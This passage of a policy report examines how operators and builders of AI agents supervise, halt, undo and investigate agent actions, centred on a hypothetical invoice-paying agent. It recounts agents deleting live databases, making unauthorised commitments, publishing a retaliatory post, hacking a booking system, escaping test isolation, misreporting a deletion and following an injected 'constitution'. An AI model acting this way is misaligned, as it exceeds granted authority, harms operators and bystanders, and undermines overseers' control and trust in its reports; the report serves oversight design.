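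People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar period, the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic takes these changes as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

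That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of mistakes caught. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. People also seem to supervise difficult work less. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

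Coding is also easier to oversee, because a programmer can run the code and compare it with the old version before releasing it, whereas the wholesaler can't try out a payment before making it.

In August 2026 Anthropic made its checking software the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. The software blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. This moves part of the supervision from the operator to the builder. An operator that accepts the default can't easily measure how often the software misses a dangerous command. The builder should therefore bear more responsibility for a missed command than it did when a user clicked "approve". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

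### Keeping reviewers alert

Better working conditions could raise the catch rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent wears down the skills it requires. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work, and the less prepared they are when the machine fails.

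Mitchell and colleagues want builders to group related actions into one batch, leave checks that need no judgement to software, and make reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Operators would give staff breaks, rotate them, have them regularly do the task without AI, and keep people who benefit from an approval away from the decision. The researchers give reasons for this set of measures but don't test it on agents.

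The most useful suggestion is to plant known errors. If an operator added one fake error an hour to the reviewers' work, it would learn how many they catch, and the reviewers would no longer go 17 hours without an error to find. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The builder would have to provide a safe way to do it, so that nobody accidentally pays a fake invoice.

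The planted errors might have to be frequent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (from just six people) when a correct task came in between. The overall rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw the results of their first three tasks, although practice may explain part of the gain.

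Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use a clerk's poor score to blame the clerk for a real loss, even though the same score is evidence that the employer knew the check was weak.

### What builders let operators see

Reviewers can check only what the product records. Of the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions and six showed only summaries of its reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many workplace products, public documents didn't show whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Yet six of these products could start work without a person, in response to an event such as an incoming email.

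Operators also need to know what to look for. Across all 30 products, not just the workplace ones, 135 of the 240 entries for publicly available safety information were blank. Only four products had a system card, a document describing tests and known weaknesses, for the agent itself and not just the underlying model. A wholesaler can't write an alarm for a weakness that only the builder knows about, so a builder that doesn't disclose one should bear more of the blame when the operator misses it.

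Builders could also publish how much human review their product needs, since buyers can't tell this from accuracy scores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For the 200 agents, that would be the difference between about 16 reviewers and 12.

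For now, many organisations limit the problem by keeping agents on short tasks. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Deciding before the agent runs

Baum and colleagues propose setting an agent's rules in advance, which would also reduce the need for reviewers. They call this "anticipatory oversight" and the written rules a "normative agenda".

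This approach can deal with a kind of mistake that the staffing calculation leaves out. In one example, an agent handling a researcher's correspondence has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. A reviewer could check each refusal separately and find nothing wrong. The wholesaler's agent might similarly pay large suppliers first each day until a small one runs out of cash. To notice this, someone would have to look at a month of payments together and already know that the wholesaler wants to treat small suppliers fairly.

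There is some evidence that people think harder about plans than about single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. But users may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the figures don't show how many dangerous plans they catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

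*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an incident that shows what rules set in advance would have to cover. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't afford that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A rule against financial commitments is easy to think of but harder to enforce. A spending limit on a bank card wouldn't have stopped the agent from making a promise, so other software would have had to recognise the promise and hold it until morning.

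In the other incident, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had let it write blog posts and hadn't read this one. Few people would have thought to forbid retaliation, but a rule that someone must read every post before publication would have stopped the attack even if no one had predicted it.

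Advance rules therefore seem most dependable when they cover a type of action, such as publishing or signing, rather than a type of misbehaviour. Each such rule means that a person must again approve some actions, so the operator has to use these rules sparingly. If the rules for the 200 agents refer 2% of actions to a person, that creates 24 reviews an hour, which take 48 minutes. With so few requests, the reviewer is also more likely to read each one properly.

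Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the paperwork can create an illusion of control. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and sign them off without changing anything the agent does. Their account also covers only cases with one human in charge. At the wholesaler, a manager might write the rules and a clerk read the logs, with neither responsible for revising the rules.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet their conditions. The system has to preserve the reasons behind the rules, keep records that a person can compare with them, and adopt revisions promptly. They conclude that organisations should wait to use high-risk agents that need this kind of oversight but can't yet support it. That would be too strict for the invoice agent, because payment software can block a new bank account without storing the reason for the rule. The advice is easier to defend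 for the recruitment agent, which has to weigh people's circumstances in ways that a simple block can't.

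## Whether an operator can stop, limit or undo an agent's actions

Noticing a bad payment helps the wholesaler only if someone can then stop the agent, limit what it does next or get the money back. The wholesaler, the agent's builder and the bank each hold only some of the controls for this.

### Who holds which control

| Control | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's passwords and access tokens | Operator | The agent may have found others |
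| Cap spending or the number of actions | Operator, usually through the bank or payment software | Bad payments below the cap still go through |
| Require a person's confirmation | Operator, if the product can pause | People approve out of habit |
| Cut network access | Whoever runs the computers the agent works on | It may interrupt a task halfway |
| Withdraw access to the model | Model maker | It may stop many customers' agents at once |
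| Update the agent or disable a feature | Agent builder | It can't reach copies that customers run themselves |
| Refuse, delay or reverse an action | Bank, website or software host | They rarely know what the operator wanted |

If the builder hosts the invoice agent, the agent would keep paying invoices even if the wholesaler shut down all its own computers. Revoking the agent's access to the bank account is a better emergency measure because it works wherever the agent runs.

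A bank or website can refuse an agent's request even when the operator is not monitoring the agent. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should have the final say when an agent uses a customer's account. A platform with an unlimited veto can protect its systems and other customers, but it can also shut out agents that threaten its business. If the customer decides, the agent's provider has too little reason to prevent harm to anyone else. Zhang and Xu would make platforms admit agents that meet a verified standard and let them refuse the rest. The standard would require that customers can revoke an agent's access and that its actions can be audited. The proposal rests on an economic model, with simulations that only illustrate it, but it would at least mean that someone had checked, before the agent reached the bank, that the customer could revoke its access.

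### How many payments leave before the agent stops

Suppose someone tampers with the wholesaler's supplier list so that every payment goes to a fraudster. The agent pays the day's 60 invoices, each for €2,000, in one batch. It makes a payment every four seconds, so the whole batch would take four minutes. An alarm goes off 60 seconds after the first payment, a manager takes another 60 seconds to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds to work. In those 155 seconds, the agent sends 39 payments worth €78,000.

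The wholesaler's €50,000 limit doesn't help, because it applies to each payment separately. The table shows what happens if the wholesaler changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Payments lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | €78,000 |
| Alarm after 30 seconds instead of 60 | 32 | €64,000 |
| Halt works instantly | 30 | €60,000 |
| Software halts the agent without waiting for the manager | 24 | €48,000 |
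| Cap of €20,000 an hour | 10 | €20,000 |
| Cap of €5,000 a day on accounts the wholesaler has never paid before | 2 | €4,000 |
| Payments wait until the next morning | 0, if someone cancels them | €0 |

An instant halt would be hard to build and would prevent nine payments. The hourly cap prevents 29 and restricts the wholesaler very little, since the agent can still pay €120,000 of invoices over six hours. Preventing all 29 depends on someone responding within the hour, before the agent can send another €20,000.

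The cap on new accounts works best here because a new account is the sign of fraud. It would also have blocked the original €40,000 forgery, a single payment that would have gone through before an operator could stop the agent. But the cap wouldn't prevent an agent from paying genuine suppliers twice.

If payments were held overnight, the clerk could use the evening list to check them before the money leaves. The payment software or the bank has to enforce the hold so that the agent can't lift it. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel payments already waiting, so someone has to cancel those separately.

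These limits matter more as payments get faster. Under EU rules adopted in 2024, an instant payment in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. The same rules require banks to let customers set their own limit on these payments, so a wholesaler in the euro area can get a cap even if the agent's builder doesn't offer one.

An operator can't delay every action. A customer asking for a refund may accept an overnight wait, but an agent buying electricity at this minute's price has to place its orders immediately. When delay isn't possible, the operator has to rely on caps and on keeping the agent away from anything the operator couldn't tolerate losing.

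### What OpenAI can do that the wholesaler can't

The 35-second figure in the example comes from OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI companies. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers the company's wider safeguards, from isolated training to monitoring after release.

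Every research job needs permission each time it uses a model. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, OpenAI's control system, and the software running the model refuses the job's next request. The stop is delayed because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

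Those 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop the job. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, an agent making a payment every four seconds would make 900 payments before staff paused it. By November, the monitoring could also pause a job by itself if the risk seemed high enough.

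The wholesaler can't copy this system because it doesn't run the model. It can see what its agent did, but OpenAI can also inspect a model's reasoning and internal activity. OpenAI has safety and security teams to call when an alert comes in, while the wholesaler has a clerk who leaves at five. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

Even OpenAI has failed to contain its own models. During internal cybersecurity tests, they got around the measures meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

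Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models get a weaker version of its monitoring. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. It may therefore raise a concern after an action is complete, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

OpenAI can automatically block an agent's further steps only if the agent's software connects in a way that lets OpenAI recognise them as part of the same conversation. Some other connections get alerts but no automatic stop, and this monitoring doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface. The agent builder chooses how the software connects, and the wholesaler operating the agent may never hear about that choice. The alerts go to the account that uses the model, which is probably the agent builder's. Even an alert marked as "paused"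 doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so someone still has to check.

### Agents that deleted live data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login problem blocked it, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that it wiped out three months of reservations.

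No one could have stopped the agent in nine seconds, so its permissions mattered much more. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that let it do anything in PocketOS's account with Railway, which hosted the database. Revoking only the access PocketOS had intended to give the agent would have left this token working.

Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes in the company's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that its process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway also delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, giving customers time to change their minds. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the delay there too.

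Railway could restore the data because it kept separate disaster backups at another site. After 30 hours of disruption, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, whose staff restored the data within half an hour. But Crane's post about the incident had drawn millions of views, and other customers can't count on such attention. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the same command deleted data immediately and permanently.

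Other operators have recovered less. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the lost data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server deleted months of work on a finished season.

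A faster halt would rarely have helped. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. If that operator had relied on the wholesaler's alarm, manager and halt, the stop would have taken effect 52 seconds after the deletion finished.

Telling an agent what not to do is also a weak control. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). If the agent had been given read-only access to the database during the freeze, it couldn't have deleted it, even if it ignored the instruction.

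### When stopping does harm

If an operator halts an agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again when it resumes the next morning. If the agent records payments before sending them, a halt between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid while the accounts show the invoice as paid.

Within one database, programmers avoid this by grouping steps into a transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. That doesn't work across the wholesaler's accounts and its bank, because neither system controls the other. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference so the bank can recognise and reject a second attempt. The agent's software should also compare its records with the bank statement before restarting.

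British law requires a self-driving car to respond safely if nobody takes over, and an agent also needs a safe way to stop. A reasonable definition of a safe stop is that the agent starts nothing new, completes or cancels its current step, and records what it has and hasn't done. Someone also has to take over any work that can't wait, and the agent should stay stopped until a person restarts it.

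An orderly stop takes longer than cutting the agent off, and it relies on the agent's software working properly. If the agent is paying a fraudster, the wholesaler should revoke its bank access immediately and sort out the accounts later. One duplicate payment of €2,000 is much easier to deal with than 21 more payments to the fraudster. If the agent is only slow or misfiling receipts, it can finish what it is doing. The builder should therefore supply both kinds of stop and explain what each leaves unfinished.

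What an agent should do when it stops also depends on its work. Refusing every request when the control system fails is sensible for OpenAI's research and for most supplier payments, which can usually wait a day. It would be dangerous for an agent that answers a gas company's emergency line, because callers reporting a leak would get no reply. That agent should pass calls to a person when it stops.

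A model maker can cause the same problem by stopping the agent's work. OpenAI has no general way to resume a conversation that its monitoring has stopped, and it tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. It advises them to keep the records and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. If the agent's builder hasn't prepared for this, the wholesaler could be left with half a batch paid and no record of which payments went through.

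### What it takes to undo an action

Restoring a backup can undo good work along with bad. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* correctly makes this point, although HYCU sells backup products. If the wholesaler restores last night's accounts, it loses every genuine order entered today, and this morning's payments disappear from the books even though the money has left the bank. Correcting only the wrong entries is slower but usually better, and requires a log that separates the agent's changes from everyone else's.

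Undoing an action often requires someone else's cooperation. A bank can ask the recipient's bank to return a fraudulent payment, but the fraudster may have already moved the money. Yao recounts that in the Davos case the organisers threatened to bar Sebastian Heyneman from the event when he couldn't pay for the sponsorship his agent had agreed to.

An agent may also harm someone who doesn't know it was involved. An Australian user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person's booking, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The gym could restore the booking only before the class.

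It is therefore better to make an action reversible before the agent takes it. Abdelwahab's rule is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. An operator can apply this by having the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save emails as drafts instead of sending them. But a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window for undoing the deletion closes on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

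### Supplying a stop and using it

The builder and the operator should share responsibility for a working way to stop the agent. The builder has to supply it, because the operator can't add one to someone else's software. Some products in the AI Agent Index had no documented way to stop the agent. The builder should also disclose how long stopping takes and whether it affects tasks already in progress. The operator has to set up the agent so that stopping it doesn't disrupt other work. For example, an agent with bank access needs its own login, so that revoking it doesn't lock out the finance department.

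The operator is responsible for using the stop. Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler sees the company's agent making fraudulent payments. If the clerk needs permission to stop it from a finance director who is on a plane, the wholesaler had a stop and failed to use it. If the clerk presses the button and the agent keeps paying in the background, the builder is at fault, though the wholesaler should still have had another way to cut off the agent, such as a phone number for the bank.

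The builder must also use the controls that only it holds. If ten customers report that the agent accepts forged invoices, each can stop its own agent, but only the builder can disable automatic payments for everyone. It must do so without waiting for every other customer to discover the fault.

OpenAI proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This is a sensible starting point, although OpenAI would benefit from sharing the responsibility with its customers. The proposal doesn't specify how much control someone needs before it is fair to give them this duty. PocketOS could have removed the powerful token from its computer, but Crane told ABC News that he had thought the company was protected.

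Practising a stop would reveal many of these problems. On an ordinary working day, the wholesaler could have the agent send a batch of one-cent payments to the wholesaler's own second account, ask the clerk to stop the agent without help, and count how many payments arrive.

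## Responding to an incident when builder and operator hold different evidence

After stopping the agent, the wholesaler still needs to find out why the agent paid €40,000 to a fraudster. The wholesaler has the invoice and the bank statement. The agent builder has the standing instructions and perhaps a log of the agent's steps, and only the model maker can examine the model. They need each other's evidence to find the cause, but they may soon be arguing about who should bear the loss.

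### Who can do each task

The operator is usually best placed to notice a harm, because a payment to a fraudster looks to the builder like any other completed task. In this case the genuine supplier may notice first, when its invoice goes unpaid. But a builder that hosts the agent for thousands of customers can see patterns that no single customer could, such as one bank account appearing in invoices sent to 12 firms.

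Containing the harm is mostly the wholesaler's job. It can ring the bank, cut off the agent's access and search for other payments to the same account. Both sides then have to save their records before anyone repairs anything. A clerk who corrects the supplier list could erase the evidence of what the agent saw, and a routine update by the builder could replace the version of the agent that made the payment.

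The wholesaler should also tell the supplier, since the builder doesn't know the supplier exists.

It is harder to decide who should find the cause. Someone may have already put the fraudster's account number in the supplier list, and the wholesaler can check that alone. The manager's instruction not to hold up invoices over small discrepancies may have led the agent to check less carefully, or the model might have accepted a line in the invoice announcing new bank details even without that instruction. To tell these last two apart, someone has to rerun the agent on the same invoice with and without the manager's instruction. The builder can do that, but only if the wholesaler hands over the invoice and its own instructions, which may turn out to be evidence against the wholesaler.

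Whoever controls the faulty part has to repair it. The wholesaler can delete the manager's instruction, and the builder can make the agent hold payments to changed accounts. Only the model maker can retrain the model to be less likely to accept false claims. That may take months, so the builder will normally have to work around the weakness.

Checking the repair takes more than one test. If the unrepaired agent would pay this forgery in three attempts out of ten, it has a 70% chance of passing a single retest and about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. The builder can easily run hundreds of these tests, while the wholesaler should run a few in its own setup, where the repair might conflict with local instructions.

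Only the builder can warn the other operators, because only the builder knows who they are.

### Which reports the law requires

Suppose the wholesaler's recruitment agent, which is high-risk under the EU AI Act, turns out to have rejected nearly every applicant over 50. Article 26(5) would require the wholesaler to tell the builder immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it couldn't reach the builder, it would take over the builder's duty to report. Article 72 requires the builder to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life, including data from operators. Where relevant, the builder must also analyse how the agent interacts with other AI systems, which fills a small part of the gap in rules on agents from different companies.

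Article 73 requires the builder to report "serious incidents", which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Age discrimination in hiring would probably qualify as such a breach.

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the builder must report as soon as it establishes that the agent probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a critical infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it is unclear whether a slow operator could use up the builder's time. The European Commission's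 *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form, at least has separate entries for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report.

The builder must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before it alters the agent in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A builder that updates its agent every week would therefore need to keep a working copy of the old version.

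The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 26 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so a builder probably doesn't owe a report before then. The exemption for older systems whose design hasn't changed significantly also covers incident reporting.

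The guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. One example is a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Yao points out that the law does not specify how to divide responsibility for a particular harm between user and developer. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for similar reports. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

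| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Is a report due for the forged invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Operator and builder of a high-risk system | Operator immediately; builder within 2, 10 or 15 days | No, because paying invoices isn't high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Maker of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Almost certainly not, because the harm is too small |
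| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No |
| EU data protection law | The business that controls the personal data | 72 hours | Only if personal data leaked, for example because the fraudster got into a mailbox |
| EU rules on financial firms' computer systems | The bank | Within 24 hours of noticing a major incident | No, because one bad payment isn't a major incident |

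If the wholesaler sells food, EU cybersecurity law may also require it to report significant security incidents, but a single €40,000 loss probably isn't large enough to count as one.

The wholesaler will call its bank anyway, because it wants the money back, and its insurer may set a deadline for claims. But the wholesaler doesn't have to tell the builder unless the contract requires it, so the builder might never find out that its agent paid forged invoices.

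### The "Agents of Chaos" study

Even full reporting wouldn't always settle who was responsible. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access, storage and nearly unrestricted use of a virtual computer. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, but other people could write to it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper describes 11 cases in which they succeeded and several in which the agents resisted. The study shows that such failures are possible, but it wasn't designed to measure how common they are.

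In one case, a researcher called Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from its owner, Chris. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie confirmed twice when Ash asked whether to go ahead.

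Ash then wiped its own email setup, lost access to its mail and announced that the secret was gone. But Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website. Chris, who hadn't approved any of this, had to reinstall the email software by hand. The next day, when asked to write about its work, Ash published an account of the incident on a social network for agents.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of the agent software or the model maker was at fault, but don't choose among them. Natalie asked for the deletion but had no control over what a stranger's agent would accept. Chris gave Ash the power to wipe the account but didn't know about the request. The software developers let an agent have such broad access, and the model maker trained a model that took a stranger's consent as sufficient. Almost any of them could have prevented the loss,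 so it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible, but it would also be unfair to hold one of them responsible for all of it.

An account of an incident can easily become inaccurate when it is summarized. According to the summary in the paper's discussion, Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server, but the detailed case study describes only the loss of the local setup. A regulator who received just the summary would have overestimated the damage.

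Responsibility is even harder to trace when agents influence each other. Another researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a shared "constitution", then edited the document to add harmful instructions disguised as holidays. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. If that agent had gone on to cause harm, its owner might never have heard of the researcher who edited the document.

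These agents were early prototypes with far more freedom than a careful business would allow. The wholesaler's agent shouldn't be able to install software or rewrite its own instructions. But it does take messages from strangers, which is how most of these failures began.

### What a useful record contains

Yao wants courts to treat the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence. A user's intentions are hard to prove from a vague instruction, and nobody can yet read a model's internal workings reliably enough for a trial. The log can show where the agent exceeded its authorisation, but it is less helpful for explaining why. Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins but corrected its first diagnosis only after rerunning the models. A good record therefore has to be complete enough for someone to repeat the run.

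| What to record | What it would reveal about the forged invoice | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the builder, the operator and the user, with the date of each change | Whether the manager's line about discrepancies was in force | Each party has its own |
| Model version and settings | Which model to use for the rerun | Model maker and agent builder |
| Documents the agent read, in their original form | Whether the email came from the supplier's real address | Operator |
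| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent looked up the old account number, and what it found | Whoever hosts the agent |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the agent could have changed the supplier list itself | Operator and bank |
| Approvals, including what the person saw | Whether anyone had a real chance to object | Whoever hosts the approval screen |
| Messages to and from other agents | Whether another agent supplied the new bank details | Each firm involved |

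The software that carries out each action should write the log entries, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In the study, an agent named Ash reported a deletion that hadn't happened. An agent also must not be able to change the log. The agents studied could edit their own memory files, and Ash removed names from its daily logs when an angry researcher demanded it.

It makes sense for whoever hosts the agent to keep the log and automatically send the operator a copy. Otherwise the operator would have to ask its likely opponent in a dispute for the evidence. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months, which will apply only to high-risk systems, is also short. If a supplier allows 60 days for payment and then spends two months sending reminders, four of the six months have passed before anyone looks for a fault. Once someone reports a harm, both sides should keep all records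 related to it until they have settled the matter.

A log this detailed creates privacy risks. The recruitment agent's log would contain applicants' addresses, work histories and perhaps illnesses, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The operator could keep the record of the agent's steps longer than the documents, and replace names with codes. But removing too much makes a rerun impossible, because the agent might have reacted to a deleted detail. Restricting who may open the full log and recording each access would protect applicants while preserving the evidence.

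Trade secrets are easier to protect. The builder may not want customers to read its standing instructions, but it can give the wholesaler a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The builder could then show the instructions to a neutral expert, who could confirm that they were the ones in force that day. A company under investigation by the EU's AI Office can already see the office's file, under negotiated terms that protect other firms' business secrets.

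### From one report to a correction for everyone

An aviation regulator can turn one airline's report into an airworthiness directive that every operator must obey. The AI Act will have parts of such a system for high-risk agents. A builder that finds its agent doesn't comply with the Act must correct, disable or withdraw it and inform operators. After receiving a serious incident report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. Operators must also follow the builder's instructions for use, so the builder could make a new safeguard compulsory by adding it to those instructions.

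These powers don't cover the invoice agent. Customers set it up in different ways, so a correction notice would have to describe the risky setup, such as instructions to pay quickly combined with permission to edit the supplier list.

The notice could require every operator with that setup to start holding payments to recently changed bank accounts within 48 hours and to install a repaired version within 30 days. Firms that run their own copies would have to confirm that they had made both changes.

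One objection is that fraudsters would learn from the notice which agents to attack. A notice about a loose pilot's seat doesn't carry this risk, but thousands of people would profit from knowing how to get an agent to pay a fraudulent invoice. Software companies have the same problem with security flaws, and they usually prepare a fix before publishing the details. The 48-hour hold could likewise be issued without an explanation.

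It is also hard to decide when a single report justifies ordering every firm to make a change. The wholesaler's loss may have come from its own bad supplier list, in which case a compulsory change would inconvenience thousands of firms for nothing. The builder should first have to reproduce the fault and let someone outside the company check its conclusion.

### Identifying the agent

An investigation can't start if nobody knows whose agent acted. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No human chose that combination, and the operator may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan wants the law to require a log of every handoff that records which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity,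 because without one even a perfect log couldn't be used to trace an action to a company.

An agent also needs to verify who is giving it orders. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher changed their display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash detected the impersonation in the existing chat channel because the researcher's user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative control. Checking the user ID in every channel would have prevented this on that platform, but an agent that also uses email and other services has no single ID to check.

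Identification would show that the wholesaler's agent made the payment, which everyone already knows, but it wouldn't show who fooled the agent. Criminals could steal an identity or run agents without one. A permanent identifier would also let websites track people through their agents. One possible compromise is an identifier that works like a number plate, which anyone could see but only an authority or a court could use to look up the operator.

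### Shared databases and independent investigators

If 50 wholesalers each lose money to the same trick, a shared database might reveal the trick sooner than any of them could alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor and has developed a Common Reporting Framework. The European Commission says it wants its own incident reporting to align with both. But the monitor relies on news coverage, and a forged invoice at a medium-sized wholesaler rarely makes the news.

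Companies also have good reasons not to volunteer a report, which might embarrass them or help someone sue them. For the most powerful models, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may ease a company's worry about the regulator more than its worry about being sued by a customer.

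In the United States, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses. Its staff can call the reporter with questions before removing the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A similar system for AI agents would need to keep the model version and the setup after removing the company's name, since a report containing only "agent paid forged invoice" wouldn't help anyone find the fault. Even then, nobody could judge how dangerous a product is from the number of reports unless the builder also disclosed how many tasks the product performs.

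Someone still has to work out what caused the incident. Britain's planned inspectors for self-driving vehicles will investigate without assigning blame, and similar inspectors could investigate incidents involving agents. The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act let the AI Office appoint independent experts and order companies to explain their systems and preserve data. But those powers are for enforcing the Act, and they usually don't apply when separate firms made the model and the agent, which is when the firms are most likely to blame each other. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the expertise or money to oversee agents effectively.

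Independent investigators could choose clusters of similar reports, since they couldn't look into every €40,000 loss. They could bring the operators' records and watch the model maker run the tests, because model makers would resist handing over a model worth billions. The model maker would need to keep the relevant version available until the investigators finished, even if it had stopped selling it.

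## How the division of losses changes the care each side takes

Investigators can establish what the builder and the wholesaler each failed to do only after the money has gone. How the two sides expect to divide a loss affects the care they take beforehand, including how many forged invoices the builder tests and whether the wholesaler pays a clerk to ring suppliers. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the 1970s, often using drivers and pedestrians as the example, and the model needs little change for a builder and an operator.

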